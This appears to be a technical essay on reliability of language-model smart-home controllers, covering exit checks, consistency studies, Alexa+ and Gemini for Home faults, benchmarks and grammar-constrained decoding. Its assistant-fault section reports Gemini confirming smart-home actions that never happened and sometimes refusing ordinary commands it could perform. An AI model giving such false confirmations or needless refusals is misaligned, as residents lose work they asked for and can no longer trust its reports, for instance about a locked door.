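The process begins in an accepted state $s^-$. Within the region $B$, the model can write drafts, call tools and take a different route each time. The exit check $G$ then accepts a result $y$ only if its projection satisfies a set of conditions $C$:

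$$G(s^-, \pi(y)) = \text{accept} \iff \pi(y) \models C$$

An accepted result becomes the new state $s^+$, and a rejected one leaves the state unchanged. Engineers set the projection and the conditions before the run, and the model cannot change them. The model's output can therefore vary while the rule for accepting it stays the same.

Mandl and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that adds a check for international bank account numbers to a payment program. In one run, the agent writes code that meets all the conditions. In another, it uses a software library that isn't on the approved list, so the exit check rejects the result even though the code may work. A third run produces code that is structured differently but has the same relevant properties, and the exit check accepts it as equivalent to the first. But if nobody specified whether account numbers may contain lowercase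 letters, two accepted programs could differ on whether they allow them, because neither the projection nor the conditions cover that property.

The exit check can also accept results that aren't equivalent, so the envelope doesn't guarantee the same command each time, even though every accepted command meets the conditions. For example, if the only condition on a heater is an upper limit of 24 °C, both 20 °C and 21 °C pass, and the room may be a degree warmer on some nights than on others.

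When to check a model's output depends on whether its effects can be undone. A programmer can discard code that fails a check, but if a home system wrongly unlocks a door, a burglar may get in before anyone can correct the mistake. A home system therefore has to check each command before it reaches the device. When an effect is irreversible and the result is hard to check, Mandl and colleagues recommend requiring human approval or not using a language model at run time. Their proposal is conceptual, and they haven't measured how well it works.

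### A thermostat set to 21, 21.0 and 70 F

Suppose a resident asks for 21 °C in the bedroom, and five runs of the controller produce "21", "21.0", "70 F", "12" and "26". All five strings differ. A sensible projection converts each value to degrees Celsius and rounds it to the nearest whole degree. Since 70 °F is about 21.1 °C, the first three outputs all become 21.

| Output | Projection | Equivalent to "21" | Between 16 and 30 °C |
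|---|---|---|---|
| "21" | 21 °C | Yes | Yes |
| "21.0" | 21 °C | Yes | Yes |
| "70 F" | 21 °C | Yes | Yes |
| "12" | 12 °C | No | No |
| "26" | 26 °C | No | Yes |

The limits in the last column come from the example thermostat in *Trail* (2026), a paper on controlling homes with small local models. An exit check with these limits stops the 12 but lets the 26 through. When a resident names a temperature, the check can also require the command to match that temperature, which would stop the 26 as well. That isn't possible for a request such as "make it warmer", which contains no number. The system in *Trail* made one mistake in a set of example requests, choosing 26 °C when it had to decide for itself how far to raise the temperature.

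A badly chosen projection can make the comparison wrong. Without rounding, 21.1 and 21 count as different and the test raises a false alarm. If the code keeps only the digits, "70 F" loses its unit and becomes 70. If it keeps only the device and the type of action, all five outputs are equivalent, including the 12. The projection should probably also keep whether the heater is on, because the instructions in *SMH-Bench* treat a temperature request as already satisfied only if the device is running and has the requested value.

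Rounding to the nearest degree separates 21.4 from 21.6, which are 0.2 degrees apart, but groups 20.6 with 21.4, which are 0.8 degrees apart. An engineer might prefer to treat two settings as equivalent whenever they are within half a degree of each other, but no projection can express that rule. Under the rule, 21.0 matches 21.4 and 21.4 matches 21.8, but 21.0 doesn't match 21.8. A projection that gives 21.0 the same value as 21.4, and 21.4 the same value as 21.8, must also give 21.0 the same value as 21.8. For a bedroom heater, rounding causes a few false alarms, and it doesn't affect the limits in the exit check if the code applies them to the exact value.

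### From search terms to doses and door names

A small change can be harmless or dangerous depending on which argument it affects. An agent that searches for "budget" in one run and "budget report" in the next will probably find the email either way. But one extra zero turns a dose of 10 mg into 100 mg, and swapping two digits changes a robot arm's angle from 15 degrees to 51. If "lock the back door" produces a command for the front door, only one argument has changed, but the back door stays unlocked.

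*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reran clinical agents on identical tasks. In one test, three answers differed in their wording and in the type of shock diagnosed, but named the same action. The answers are equivalent if the next step uses only the action. If the diagnosis also goes into the patient's file, the projection has to keep it, and the answers are not equivalent.

In another task, an agent recorded the same blood pressure in three ways. One run stored "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers. Another stored 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, the lower number, and a third stored 77 under that code. The second run's record shows dangerously high diastolic pressure, although the real value was 77. A projection that kept only the fact that the agent recorded a blood pressure would treat all three runs as equivalent. To detect the error,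 the projection has to keep both the number and its code.

The choice of projection therefore determines which hazards a comparison can reveal. Mandl and colleagues offer no general method for deriving a projection from a system's requirements. For a home, it seems safest to keep every argument that reaches a device and drop only the text that the resident reads or hears. This projection may be too fine and raise false alarms that take an engineer some time to check, but that is better than missing an unlocked door, which can happen when the projection is too coarse.

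### Agreement as evidence of correctness

An agent that does the same thing every time is more likely to be right. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models at temperature 0.7, ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from several documents. The models were right 82 to 87 percent of the time when the ten runs contained at most two different sequences of actions, and 41 to 65 percent of the time when they contained four or more. Hard questions cause both variety and mistakes, which explains part of the gap. After Mehta allowed for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy remained for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

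Forcing the runs to agree doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Mehta also tested 20 of the questions at temperature zero. The average number of distinct action sequences per question fell from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, but their accuracy stayed at 85 and 75 percent. The test was small, but the result makes sense. Disagreement between runs is useful because it shows that the model had several plausible options. Temperature zero hides those options without making the model better at choosing between them.

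An engineer can use the disagreement instead of suppressing it. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy for three of the four models rose from between 74 and 82 percent on single runs to 87 or 88 percent. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, gained only about one point. However, the three models that improved answered only 54 to 62 percent of the questions. A home controller could ask the resident whenever its runs disagreed, and simple commands would probably cause fewer disagreements than these questions did. The controller would have to compare projected commands to avoid asking the resident to choose between "21" and "21.0".

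*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on newer models still often fail some runs of a task they can solve. It tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task, at temperature zero where the supplier allowed it. The paper defines outcome consistency for a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04, and an agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five or fails all five.

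Rabanser and colleagues chose this form of score to measure consistency separately from ability. They point out that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, since engineers can find those tasks and put guardrails around them. They also report safety separately from their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent.

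### When the runs agree on a mistake

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) put 230 questions about over-the-counter medicines to eight models, five times each. One question was whether somebody who took 650 mg of Tylenol at 8 am could take another dose now. The study defines consistency as the share of runs that give the most common answer, so a model that wrongly answers "yes" five times is perfectly consistent. A user who repeated the question to check would become more confident in a dangerous answer.

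In Mehta's experiment, agents took a consistent route to a wrong answer on 5.5 to 10 percent of the questions. These cases made up 61 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only 25 percent of the errors made by Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose behaviour varied most. Repeating a task would therefore expose a smaller share of the more consistent model's mistakes. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found a similar pattern on 21 of 94 questions, where at least 60 percent of runs gave the same answer but no more than 20 percent of runs were correct.

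On Mehta's hardest questions, about 30 percent of the consistent "wrong" answers were right. The marking was too strict about differences in form from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". The other 70 percent were real mistakes.

Mehta suggests that an agent that takes a wrong step early tends to stay on the wrong path, and that consistent errors occur where the model lacks the necessary knowledge. The same can happen with a home controller. Suppose the device list calls the back door "garden door", and the model takes "back door" to mean the door at the back of the garage. Because nothing in the input corrects this misunderstanding, the model will lock the garage every time the request is repeated. Renaming the device would fix the problem.

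Taking a vote among many runs doesn't solve the problem either. According to the analysis in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026), after enough runs the most common answer is almost certain to be the one that is most likely on a single run, even if that answer is wrong. The controller that responds to "night then, see you" by unlocking the door 55 percent of the time and locking it otherwise would unlock it about 84 percent of the time under a majority vote among 101 runs.

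Mouzouni groups answers that mean the same, such as "42", "42.0" and "forty-two", before counting them. This grouping can change which answer wins. Suppose the thermostat controller writes "12" in 40 percent of runs, "21" in 25 percent, "21.0" in 20 percent and "70 F" in 15 percent. In a vote on the raw text, 12 °C wins, but after grouping, 21 °C wins by 60 percent to 40.

Repeated runs may reveal least about controllers that write short commands. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

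$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is error from mistakes the model makes consistently, and variance is error from mistakes that change between runs. In tests of models from 2025, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. If the same holds in a home, a controller that writes one short command will have a larger share of consistent mistakes than one that reasons for longer or takes more actions, and repeating the request won't expose them.

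Finding those mistakes takes information from outside the model. Mouzouni uses an answer key, a program or a human reviewer to mark the acceptable answers to a set of questions, then estimates how often the model's most common answer is among them. The estimate for GPT-4.1 on school-level maths problems was 94.6 percent. An engineer could do the same for a home by listing typical requests, asking residents which commands would be acceptable for each, and checking the controller's projected commands against their answers.

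## Home voice assistants that moved from matched sentences to language models

Before language models, a home voice assistant compared each request with sentence patterns that programmers had written. Assist, the voice assistant in the open-source home-automation program Home Assistant, still works this way, although it can also pass requests to a language model. Amazon and Google are replacing their older assistants with ones built on language models. Users have reported many faults since the change, but only some of these seem to involve the assistant responding differently to the same command.

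### Templates and slots

A sentence template is a sentence with gaps, called slots, such as "turn on the {name}". The {name} slot accepts only names that the resident has given to devices. When the resident speaks, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text. Assist then looks for a template that fits the text, reads the values from the slots and sends the matching command. If the resident says "turn on the hall lamp", Assist reads "hall lamp" from the slot and turns that lamp on.

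A single template that accepts "turn" or "switch", "on" or "off", an optional "the", and the name of any of a home's 20 devices covers 2 × 2 × 2 × 20 = 160 sentences. An engineer could test all of them. The template doesn't cover "I can't see a thing in here", so it doesn't help a resident who says that.

Sentence matching involves no random sampling and no near-tied scores that rounding errors could reorder, so the same text gives the same command until somebody edits the templates or renames a device. The assistant as a whole isn't deterministic, though, because the speech recogniser may transcribe the same request as "hall lamp" on a quiet evening and "tall lamp" when the television is on.

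Home Assistant also offers a recogniser that can produce only sentences from a prepared list. According to Home Assistant's *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home*, the software generates this list from the devices and rooms in the home. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer, it transcribes a command in under a second, while OpenAI's general-purpose recogniser Whisper needs at least five. On the newer Raspberry Pi 5, it takes 150 milliseconds. However, it can't handle commands that contain free wording, such as adding an item to a shopping list or naming a timer. Assist itself has also gained new kinds of sentence one at a time. Until the same round of updates, residents could ask it for the temperature but not use it to change the temperature.

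### Trying the templates before the model

Residents who connect a language model to Home Assistant can keep the templates. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* explains that, by default, Assist tries each request first and passes only those it can't understand to the model. Assist handles "Turn on the kitchen light" itself, while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" goes to the model. The developers added this setting, "prefer handling commands locally", after noticing that many easy commands were going to language models, which was slower and wasted tokens. The setting also makes the most common commands repeatable.

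Trying templates first doesn't protect requests that match none of them. Templates alone would refuse these requests, but a model added behind them carries out some correctly and others wrongly. For example, if a home's device list calls the back door "garden door", templates alone would reject "lock the back door", and the resident would know at once that nothing had happened. With the model added, the same request may lock the garage instead.

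The sentence matcher and the language model also have to share the conversation history. Assist can handle "Add milk to my shopping list", but if the resident then says "Add rice", the request fits no template and is unclear without the earlier one. Home Assistant therefore gives the model the recent conversation, including the commands that Assist handled without it.

### What residents found when Alexa changed

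Amazon began rolling out Alexa+, its assistant built on language models, in March 2025. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy wrote in The Verge's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (December 2025) that Alexa+ had not reliably run her coffee machine's routine since the upgrade, and gave a different excuse almost every time. She wrote that the older assistants would nearly always turn on the lights if she used the exact names. The new one struggled with basic commands but could follow complex ones, such as "I want it dimmer in here and warmer".

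Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, gave The Verge two explanations: the randomness of language models, and the requirement that they write a complete function call in exactly the syntax the device's software expects. The older "template matchers" only had to spot a keyword and the few words after it. A call with a missing field fails even if the model interpreted the request correctly. Riedl was reasoning from how such models work in general, so his account doesn't establish what went wrong with the coffee machine.

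Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* describes a better experience. The reviewer could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering that it was named "kitchen sink light". When he remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan, whereas Futurism reports that Tuohy couldn't get Alexa to control her bathroom fan properly. The old Alexa regularly failed to understand the reviewer's five-year-old son, who pauses and repeats words, but Alexa+ understood him almost every time.

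Alexa+ still had odd faults in that house. For weeks it didn't recognise a motorised kitchen curtain that the reviewer had added to the app, and then it suddenly did. It recalled a family pie recipe perfectly, but two weeks later needed extra prompting to find it.

### Google's repairs in 2026

Google offers Gemini for Home as an early-access replacement for Google Assistant, which it will retire from smart-home devices in August 2027. Google updates Gemini for Home every couple of weeks, and the release notes publicly describe faults in it. In the notes for 2 March, Google (2026) reported that "turn off the kitchen" would now affect only the lights, and that "turn off all lights" would apply only to the current home for people who have more than one. In April, Google changed how Gemini handles custom routines so that other commands would interfere with them less. In May, it reduced how often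 Gemini wrongly claimed that it couldn't play music or control lights.

A more worrying fault appeared on smartwatches in September. McNeal (2026), in *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*, collected reports from dozens of people who gave Gemini commands through watches running Google's Wear OS. Gemini told them it had carried out the action, but nothing happened. The fault affected lights, air conditioning and vacuum cleaners. Gemini worked through phones and speakers, and the Google Home app worked on the watch.

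Google said it had fixed the watches, but two weeks after the first report some drivers found that Gemini refused to control their homes from Android Auto, Google's system for cars. Nobody outside Google knew the cause. *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) describes one driver who had used such commands for months before the refusals began.

The autumn updates dealt with smaller problems. *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026) lists alarms whose volume had wrongly dropped to zero and speakers that apologised for not understanding when nobody had spoken. In November, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) described a fix for sleep timers that in rare cases had never been set. Later that month, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reported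 that Google had fixed a fault in which Gemini occasionally lost track of the conversation when people turned the living-room lights off and soon afterwards asked for them back on. Gemini had also sometimes said that nothing was playing when a resident asked it to stop the music.

These sources don't establish whether the new assistants fail more often than the old ones. Release notes list repairs but not how many homes had the problem, and Google warns that it writes its notes with Gemini's help and that they may need correcting. People are also more likely to post online when a light fails than when it works. Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told The Verge that his research had found the newer assistants less reliable. But the Consumer Reports reviewer had found the old Alexa so unreliable in its last years that he was already moving his home to other systems.

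### Which faults determinism would have cured

The table groups the main faults by their most likely cause. Most of these causes are inferred from the symptoms, because neither company has published a diagnosis.

| Reported fault | Likely cause | Would determinism have cured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee routine runs unreliably | Varying answer | Perhaps, or it might have made every attempt fail |
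| Saved recipe found once, then missed | Varying answer or failed search | Unknown |
| "Turn off the kitchen" affects more than lights | Wrong device | No |
| Lights don't come back on after "turn them back on" | Lost context | No |
| Watch confirms an action that never happened | False report | No |
| "Nothing is playing" while music plays | False report | No |
| Curtain not recognised for weeks | Unknown | No, because the failure already repeated |
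| Refusals in Android Auto | Unknown | Probably not |
| Sleep timer never set, alarm volume at zero | Unknown | Unknown |

The coffee routine is the failure that determinism would be most likely to fix. Greedy choice would produce coffee every morning if running the routine is the model's more likely response, and never if refusing is. Tuohy's description suggests that the excuses varied more than the outcome did, in which case a deterministic assistant might have refused her every day in the same words. A template would have been a more direct fix, because a routine's name is a fixed phrase that ordinary code can match.

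Context is lost when the model's input leaves out the record of an earlier command. Without that record, even a deterministic model will misunderstand "turn them back on" every time. When an assistant controls the wrong devices, the cause is usually how the software groups and labels them. One of the March repairs used the manufacturer's data to classify a device named "Table Glow" as a lamp, so that "turn on the lights" would include it.

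The watches failed almost deterministically. On one device after another, users gave a command and heard a confirmation, but nothing happened. Making the command and the confirmation repeatable wouldn't have fixed this, because the confirmation didn't depend on whether the command had been carried out. This fault also has the clearest potential for harm. A resident in bed who tells the watch to lock the front door, and hears that it is locked, has no reason to get up and check. A check outside the model has to make the confirmation depend on the state the lock reports.

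Commands that had worked for months in Android Auto stopped working. Horne suggests that Google may have changed something on its servers, but this hasn't been confirmed. Determinism wouldn't have prevented such a failure, because a deterministic assistant responds the same way to the same command only until its next update, and Google updates the assistant every couple of weeks.

### Measured accuracy

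Benchmarks provide failure rates, which the fault reports lack. *SMH-Bench*, built by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. For device commands, software checked whether the right devices had reached the right state and no other device had changed. The table shows results for the best model and the smallest model when they could query the home before acting.

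| Type of task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One clear command | 94.0% | 69.3% |
| Several devices or conditions | 84.4% | 45.6% |
| Vague request | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| Setting up an automation | 64.0% | 21.3% |
| Follow-up in a conversation | 88.5% | 65.0% |
| Use of remembered preferences | 86.0% | 57.0% |
| Question about the home | 88.0% | 76.0% |
| All tasks | 85.2% | 56.5% |

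Google moved Gemini for Home to Gemini 3.1 in May 2026 but did not give the model's size in its notes. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash scored only 86.7 percent on clear commands. A score of 94 percent still means that 9 of the 150 clear commands failed. A template assistant should get nearly all such commands right if they use the expected words, but the benchmark includes colloquial and noisy wording that many templates would reject.

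The success rate doesn't show whether the same nine would fail on every run. If they would, an engineer could add templates for them.

The best model had more trouble with automations than with vague requests. An automation is a standing rule, such as switching on the hall lights whenever a sensor detects motion, and the model has to get both the trigger and the action right. Once the model has written the rule, ordinary code runs it the same way every time, so a single mistake, possibly caused by random sampling, will recur.

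Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 61.3 percent of vague requests when it had to answer at once from a summary of the home, and on 91.3 percent when it could inspect devices and ask for clarification step by step. *SMH-Bench* also reports that models did worse in larger homes, which had up to 135 devices. It gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 95.3 percent in the simplest homes and 83.8 percent in the most complex, but both are above the model's overall average of 83.5 percent in the same setting, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

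The researchers examined the failures of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and found that missing or malformed output fields were the most common. This fits Riedl's second explanation better than his first. Engineers can prevent many of these errors by constraining the model's output to a grammar, without making its choices any less random.

Models small enough to run on a cheap hub are less ready for home use. In *On-Device LLMs for Home Assistant*, Birkmose, Reece and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial examples to run on computers without a graphics processor and produce both a device command and a spoken reply. Accuracy was about 80 to 86 percent on untidy requests written by people and on kinds of request outside the training data. A household that made 20 such requests a day would see three or four failures. Each answer took five to six seconds, which is slow for switching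 on a lamp. Compressing the weights from 16 bits to 8 did little damage, but at 4 bits the models became noticeably worse at choosing the right device and action. Their replies stayed fluent, so a resident could hear a natural-sounding reply even when the model had chosen the wrong device.

### Predictable commands or free wording

Some people want a voice assistant to work like a remote control. A columnist in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) switched Alexa+ off after a week. He had often found the old Alexa's limited understanding annoying, but he used it for lights, timers and the radio, and for those it only "had to work". People who hold this view have a good argument: when a template assistant rejects a phrase, it rejects it every time, so the resident can learn another one. If an assistant fails only intermittently, the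 resident can't learn how to avoid the failures. People also rely on voice commands for locks and heaters, where they may not see the result.

For other people, the old assistants were never predictable. The five-year-old in the Consumer Reports household got frustrating non-answers from Alexa because he couldn't produce the expected sentence. A guest who doesn't know the lamp is called "Table Glow" has a similar problem. Jain describes the older technology as 100 percent accurate, but that can be true only of requests that fit its patterns. A fair comparison has to count every request residents make, including those the template assistant would reject.

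The two sides want different kinds of consistency. The columnist wants the same words to produce the same action each day, which determinism can provide. The child needs different wordings of the same request to produce the same action. Determinism doesn't provide that, and templates provide it only for wordings that somebody thought of. Jain asks whether sufficiently high accuracy and a wider range of abilities are worth more than the old precision.

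Trying templates first avoids part of that choice. Suppose 80 percent of a household's requests fit a template and always work, and a model handles the other 20 percent with 85 percent accuracy. Overall, 97 percent of requests succeed, and the everyday ones get the same result every time. All the failures come from the model, so safety depends on which devices it can control. Home Assistant lets residents block language models from controlling anything they consider critical. A household could let the model control the lamps but accept only template commands for the lock and the heater. A guest who doesn't know the right phrase would then have to lock the door by hand.

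An assistant that uses a language model to interpret requests can ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Keverenge reports that since November, Gemini for Home can ask a follow-up question when several devices match a request, instead of guessing. Answering takes the resident a few seconds, which is reasonable for a lock but would soon become tiresome for a lamp.

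## Restricting output to a fixed grammar of commands

A command grammar restricts what the controller can send but, unlike a template, lets residents use their own words. The grammar describes every command the system will accept, and software can enforce it while the model is writing by blocking each token that would break it. Open-source tools such as Outlines and XGrammar provide this technique, called constrained decoding, and according to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), so does OpenAI's programming interface.

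### From a grammar to a mask

A grammar for a home with one lock, one heater and two lamps could look like this, where the vertical bar means "or":

```
command → lock front_door | unlock front_door
        | switch lamp state
        | heat number
lamp    → hall_lamp | desk_lamp
state   → on | off
number  → 16 | 17 | 18 | ... | 24
```

The grammar allows two commands for the lock, four for the lamps and nine for the heater, 15 in all. Software turns it into an automaton, a set of states with a list of the words that can follow each one.

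| Written so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | lock, unlock, switch, heat |
| lock *or* unlock | front_door |
| switch | hall_lamp, desk_lamp |
| switch and a lamp | on, off |
| heat | 16 to 24 |
| A complete command | End of output |

Suppose a resident says "some light, please". For the first word, the model gives "switch" 50 percent, "Sure" 45 percent and "heat" 5 percent. "Sure" isn't on the list for the starting state, so the software sets its probability to zero. This step is the mask. The remaining probabilities add up to 55 percent, so the software divides each by 0.55 to make them add up to 100 again, which gives "switch" 91 percent and "heat" 9. It draws "switch", moves to the next state, and does the same for the lamp and then for "on" or "off". At each step, the probability of a permitted token $x_i$ is

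$$q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_{t \in V} p(t \mid x_{<i})}$$

where $p$ is the model's own probability, $x_{<i}$ is the text so far and $V$ is the set of permitted tokens. Every other token gets zero. If $V$ contains a single token, as after "lock", the software writes that token however improbable the model made it.

The model's tokens don't match the words of the grammar. A model might write "unlock" as "un" and then "lock". *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this token misalignment and identifies it as the main source of complexity in these tools. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual solution, which is to track the output at two levels. A parser follows the completed words, and a lexer follows the letters of the unfinished one. After "un", the parser is still in its starting state, but the lexer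 has narrowed the options to "unlock".

### What the mask guarantees

The controller never issues a command that the grammar can't express. With the grammar above, no output can set the heater to 35 °C, whatever the resident says and whichever tokens the software draws. This limit meets the definition of a safety requirement because it holds in every run, at any sampling temperature and any server load. An engineer can read all 15 commands and consider what harm each could do.

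The mask guarantees that every output fits the grammar, even though the same input can still produce different outputs. Lee (2026) found in *Repair, Not Improvement* that the accuracy of small models under a grammar changed with the server's seed even at temperature zero, because the seed affected how the decoder broke ties.

The engineer still has to handle unfinished output. If the model reaches its length limit halfway through a command, the text is invalid even though the grammar permitted every token, so ordinary code has to discard it.

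A grammar also doesn't check whether a permitted command is appropriate when it is issued. "Unlock front_door" is equally valid at three in the morning and when a resident comes home. In an example from *Trail*, a model with 7 billion parameters responded to "good night, secure the front door" by unlocking the door and then locking it. A grammar that contains both commands would allow that sequence, because it doesn't compare one command with the next. Preventing it requires a runtime check that uses the state of the home.

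### How masking changes which command wins

The mask can also make an unlikely command the most likely one. Suppose a home has a fan and a motorised blind, but the windows open only by hand. A resident says "it's stuffy in here". For the first word, the model gives "open" 60 percent and "fan" 40 percent. After "open", it gives "window" 95 percent and "blind" 5 percent, so "open blind" has a probability of 3 percent. After "fan", it always writes "on". The grammar has no command for windows, so the mask blocks "window" after "open". This raises "open blind" to 60 percent, ahead of "fan on" at 40 percent.

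| Command | Model alone | Invalid commands discarded | Token-by-token mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| open window | 57% | – | – |
| fan on | 40% | 93% | 40% |
| open blind | 3% | 7% | 60% |

The middle column shows what would happen if the system let the model write freely and resampled whenever it produced "open window". The fan would come on 93 percent of the time (0.40 / 0.43). With a mask, "open" is a permitted first word because "open blind" is a valid command, but once "open" is drawn, the only permitted next word is "blind". The blind therefore opens 60 percent of the time under sampling, and would open every time under greedy choice, although the model gave that command a probability of only 3 percent.

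Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They prompted the model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90 percent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30 percent. The model's first digit was 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to complete the string as 00000. Özgü and colleagues calculate the effect of the same grammar on a model that treats all strings as equally likely. Each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

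Numbers can cause the same trouble. One request in *Trail* is to set a balcony light to 150 percent. If the grammar allows values from 0 to 100 and the model writes one digit at a time, it can write 1 and then 5, but the mask blocks the final 0. The light is then set to 15 percent, which the grammar allows but the user didn't request.

To avoid the distortion, the software would have to weight each permitted token by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would finish with a valid command:

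$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, \text{valid}) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \cdot c(x_{\le i})$$

Park and colleagues call $c$ the expected future grammaticality. In the stuffy-room example, $c$ is 0.05 after "open" and 1 after "fan". The weights are therefore 0.03 and 0.40, which give the 7 and 93 percent in the table. Masking replaces every $c$ above zero with 1. The equivalent formula in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) implies that masking is exact if all permitted tokens are equally likely to lead to a valid ending.

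*AdapTrack* (2025) shows how far the odds between two whole commands shift. Let $\alpha$ be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at one step, which *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the feasible mass. For two valid commands $s$ and $s'$,

$$\frac{q(s)}{q(s')} = \frac{p(s)}{p(s')} \cdot \frac{\prod_i \alpha(s'_{<i})}{\prod_i \alpha(s_{<i})}$$

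For the blind and the fan, this ratio is 0.03/0.40 × 1/0.05 = 1.5, which matches 60 percent against 40. Masking raises a command's relative probability if the model gave little probability to the permitted tokens while generating it, which usually suggests that the command doesn't fit the request.

### Methods that correct the distortion

Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, a method that starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask blocked on each path. After sampling "open blind" once, it would lower the weight of "open" from 0.60 to 0.03. With enough samples, its output converges to the right distribution, but on some problems it had barely moved closer after 2,000 samples. ASAp produced correct programs 38 percent more often than masking on one kind of problem and 73 percent less often on another.

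Two other methods target the same distribution. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) discards invalid outputs and avoids their beginnings in later attempts. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) starts from an output generated with the mask and repeatedly proposes changes, accepting each with a probability that corrects for the mask. Both need several attempts per answer, which makes them slow for simple commands such as switching on a lamp.

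SHIM, the method of Özgü and colleagues, does most of its computation before it is used to generate outputs. They let a model write 1,000 outputs without a mask, recorded the parser and lexer states at every token, and marked whether each finished output was valid. They then trained a small statistical model to estimate $c$ from the two states and the next token. On 14 grammars for short logical expressions, the average KL divergence from the correct distribution (zero when two distributions are identical) was four to five times smaller than with masking. The simpler version of SHIM took 2.5 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Results on database queries were mixed, and masking was still the best method on one of the four queries. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself with the mask switched on, rewarding good complete outputs.

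A small home probably doesn't need any of these methods. With only 15 commands, the server can compute the model's probability for each complete command and divide each by the total to get the exact probabilities. The engineer can also write the grammar so that the device comes before the action. In the stuffy room, the model would then choose among "window", "blind" and "fan" at the first step. The mask would remove "window" immediately, leaving the fan with 93 percent of the probability.

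### A door request with no way to ask

Even an exact correction can produce a dangerous command if the grammar leaves out the right response. Suppose a resident calls from upstairs, "Can you do the front door?" The model assigns a probability of 80 percent to asking what they mean, 12 percent to "unlock" and 8 percent to "lock". The grammar above has no form for a question, so the mask removes that option, and dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.20 raises "unlock" to 60 percent and "lock" to 40 percent.

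The model's prediction was uncertain, but the controller acts anyway, and the more likely action, unlocking the door, is wrong if the resident is going to bed. Greedy decoding would choose it every time. Correcting the distortion doesn't help, because both words lead to a valid command and $c$ is the same for each, so the exact probabilities are also 60% and 40%.

The obvious fix is to add "ask" and "refuse" to the grammar. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026) points out that an ambiguous request needs a question, while a request for a device that doesn't exist needs a refusal. A system that doesn't distinguish these cases may apply the request to some other device. Suppose the resident says "lock the garage" in a home whose garage has no electronic lock, and the model assigns a probability of 70 percent to refusing, 15 percent to asking, 12 percent to locking the front door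 and 3 percent to unlocking it.

| Request | Grammar | Ask | Refuse | Lock front door | Unlock front door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you do the front door?" | Lock and unlock only | – | – | 40% | 60% |
| "Can you do the front door?" | With "ask" and "refuse" | 80% | 0% | 8% | 12% |
| "Lock the garage" | Lock and unlock only | – | – | 80% | 20% |
| "Lock the garage" | With "ask" | 50% | – | 40% | 10% |
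| "Lock the garage" | With "ask" and "refuse" | 15% | 70% | 12% | 3% |

With both additions, the mask no longer changes the probabilities. With sampling, the controller would still unlock the front door 12 percent of the time after the first request, which is far too often. With greedy choice, it would ask every time, so determinism helps here, but only because the grammar contains the right answer. The controller could also unlock a door only when the probability is high, such as 95 percent, and ask otherwise. It has to apply that threshold to the model's original probabilities, because renormalising with a narrower grammar would turn 12 percent into 60.

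### Whether models use the exits

Adding "ask" and "refuse" to the grammar helps only if the model gives them enough probability. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this with questions that had no answer. It gave thirteen models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the reply text, and asked them to describe how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2 percent of its prose answers. When it had to fill in a form with a required sentiment field, it invented one in all 40 trials. When the form also allowed "insufficient evidence", it never did.

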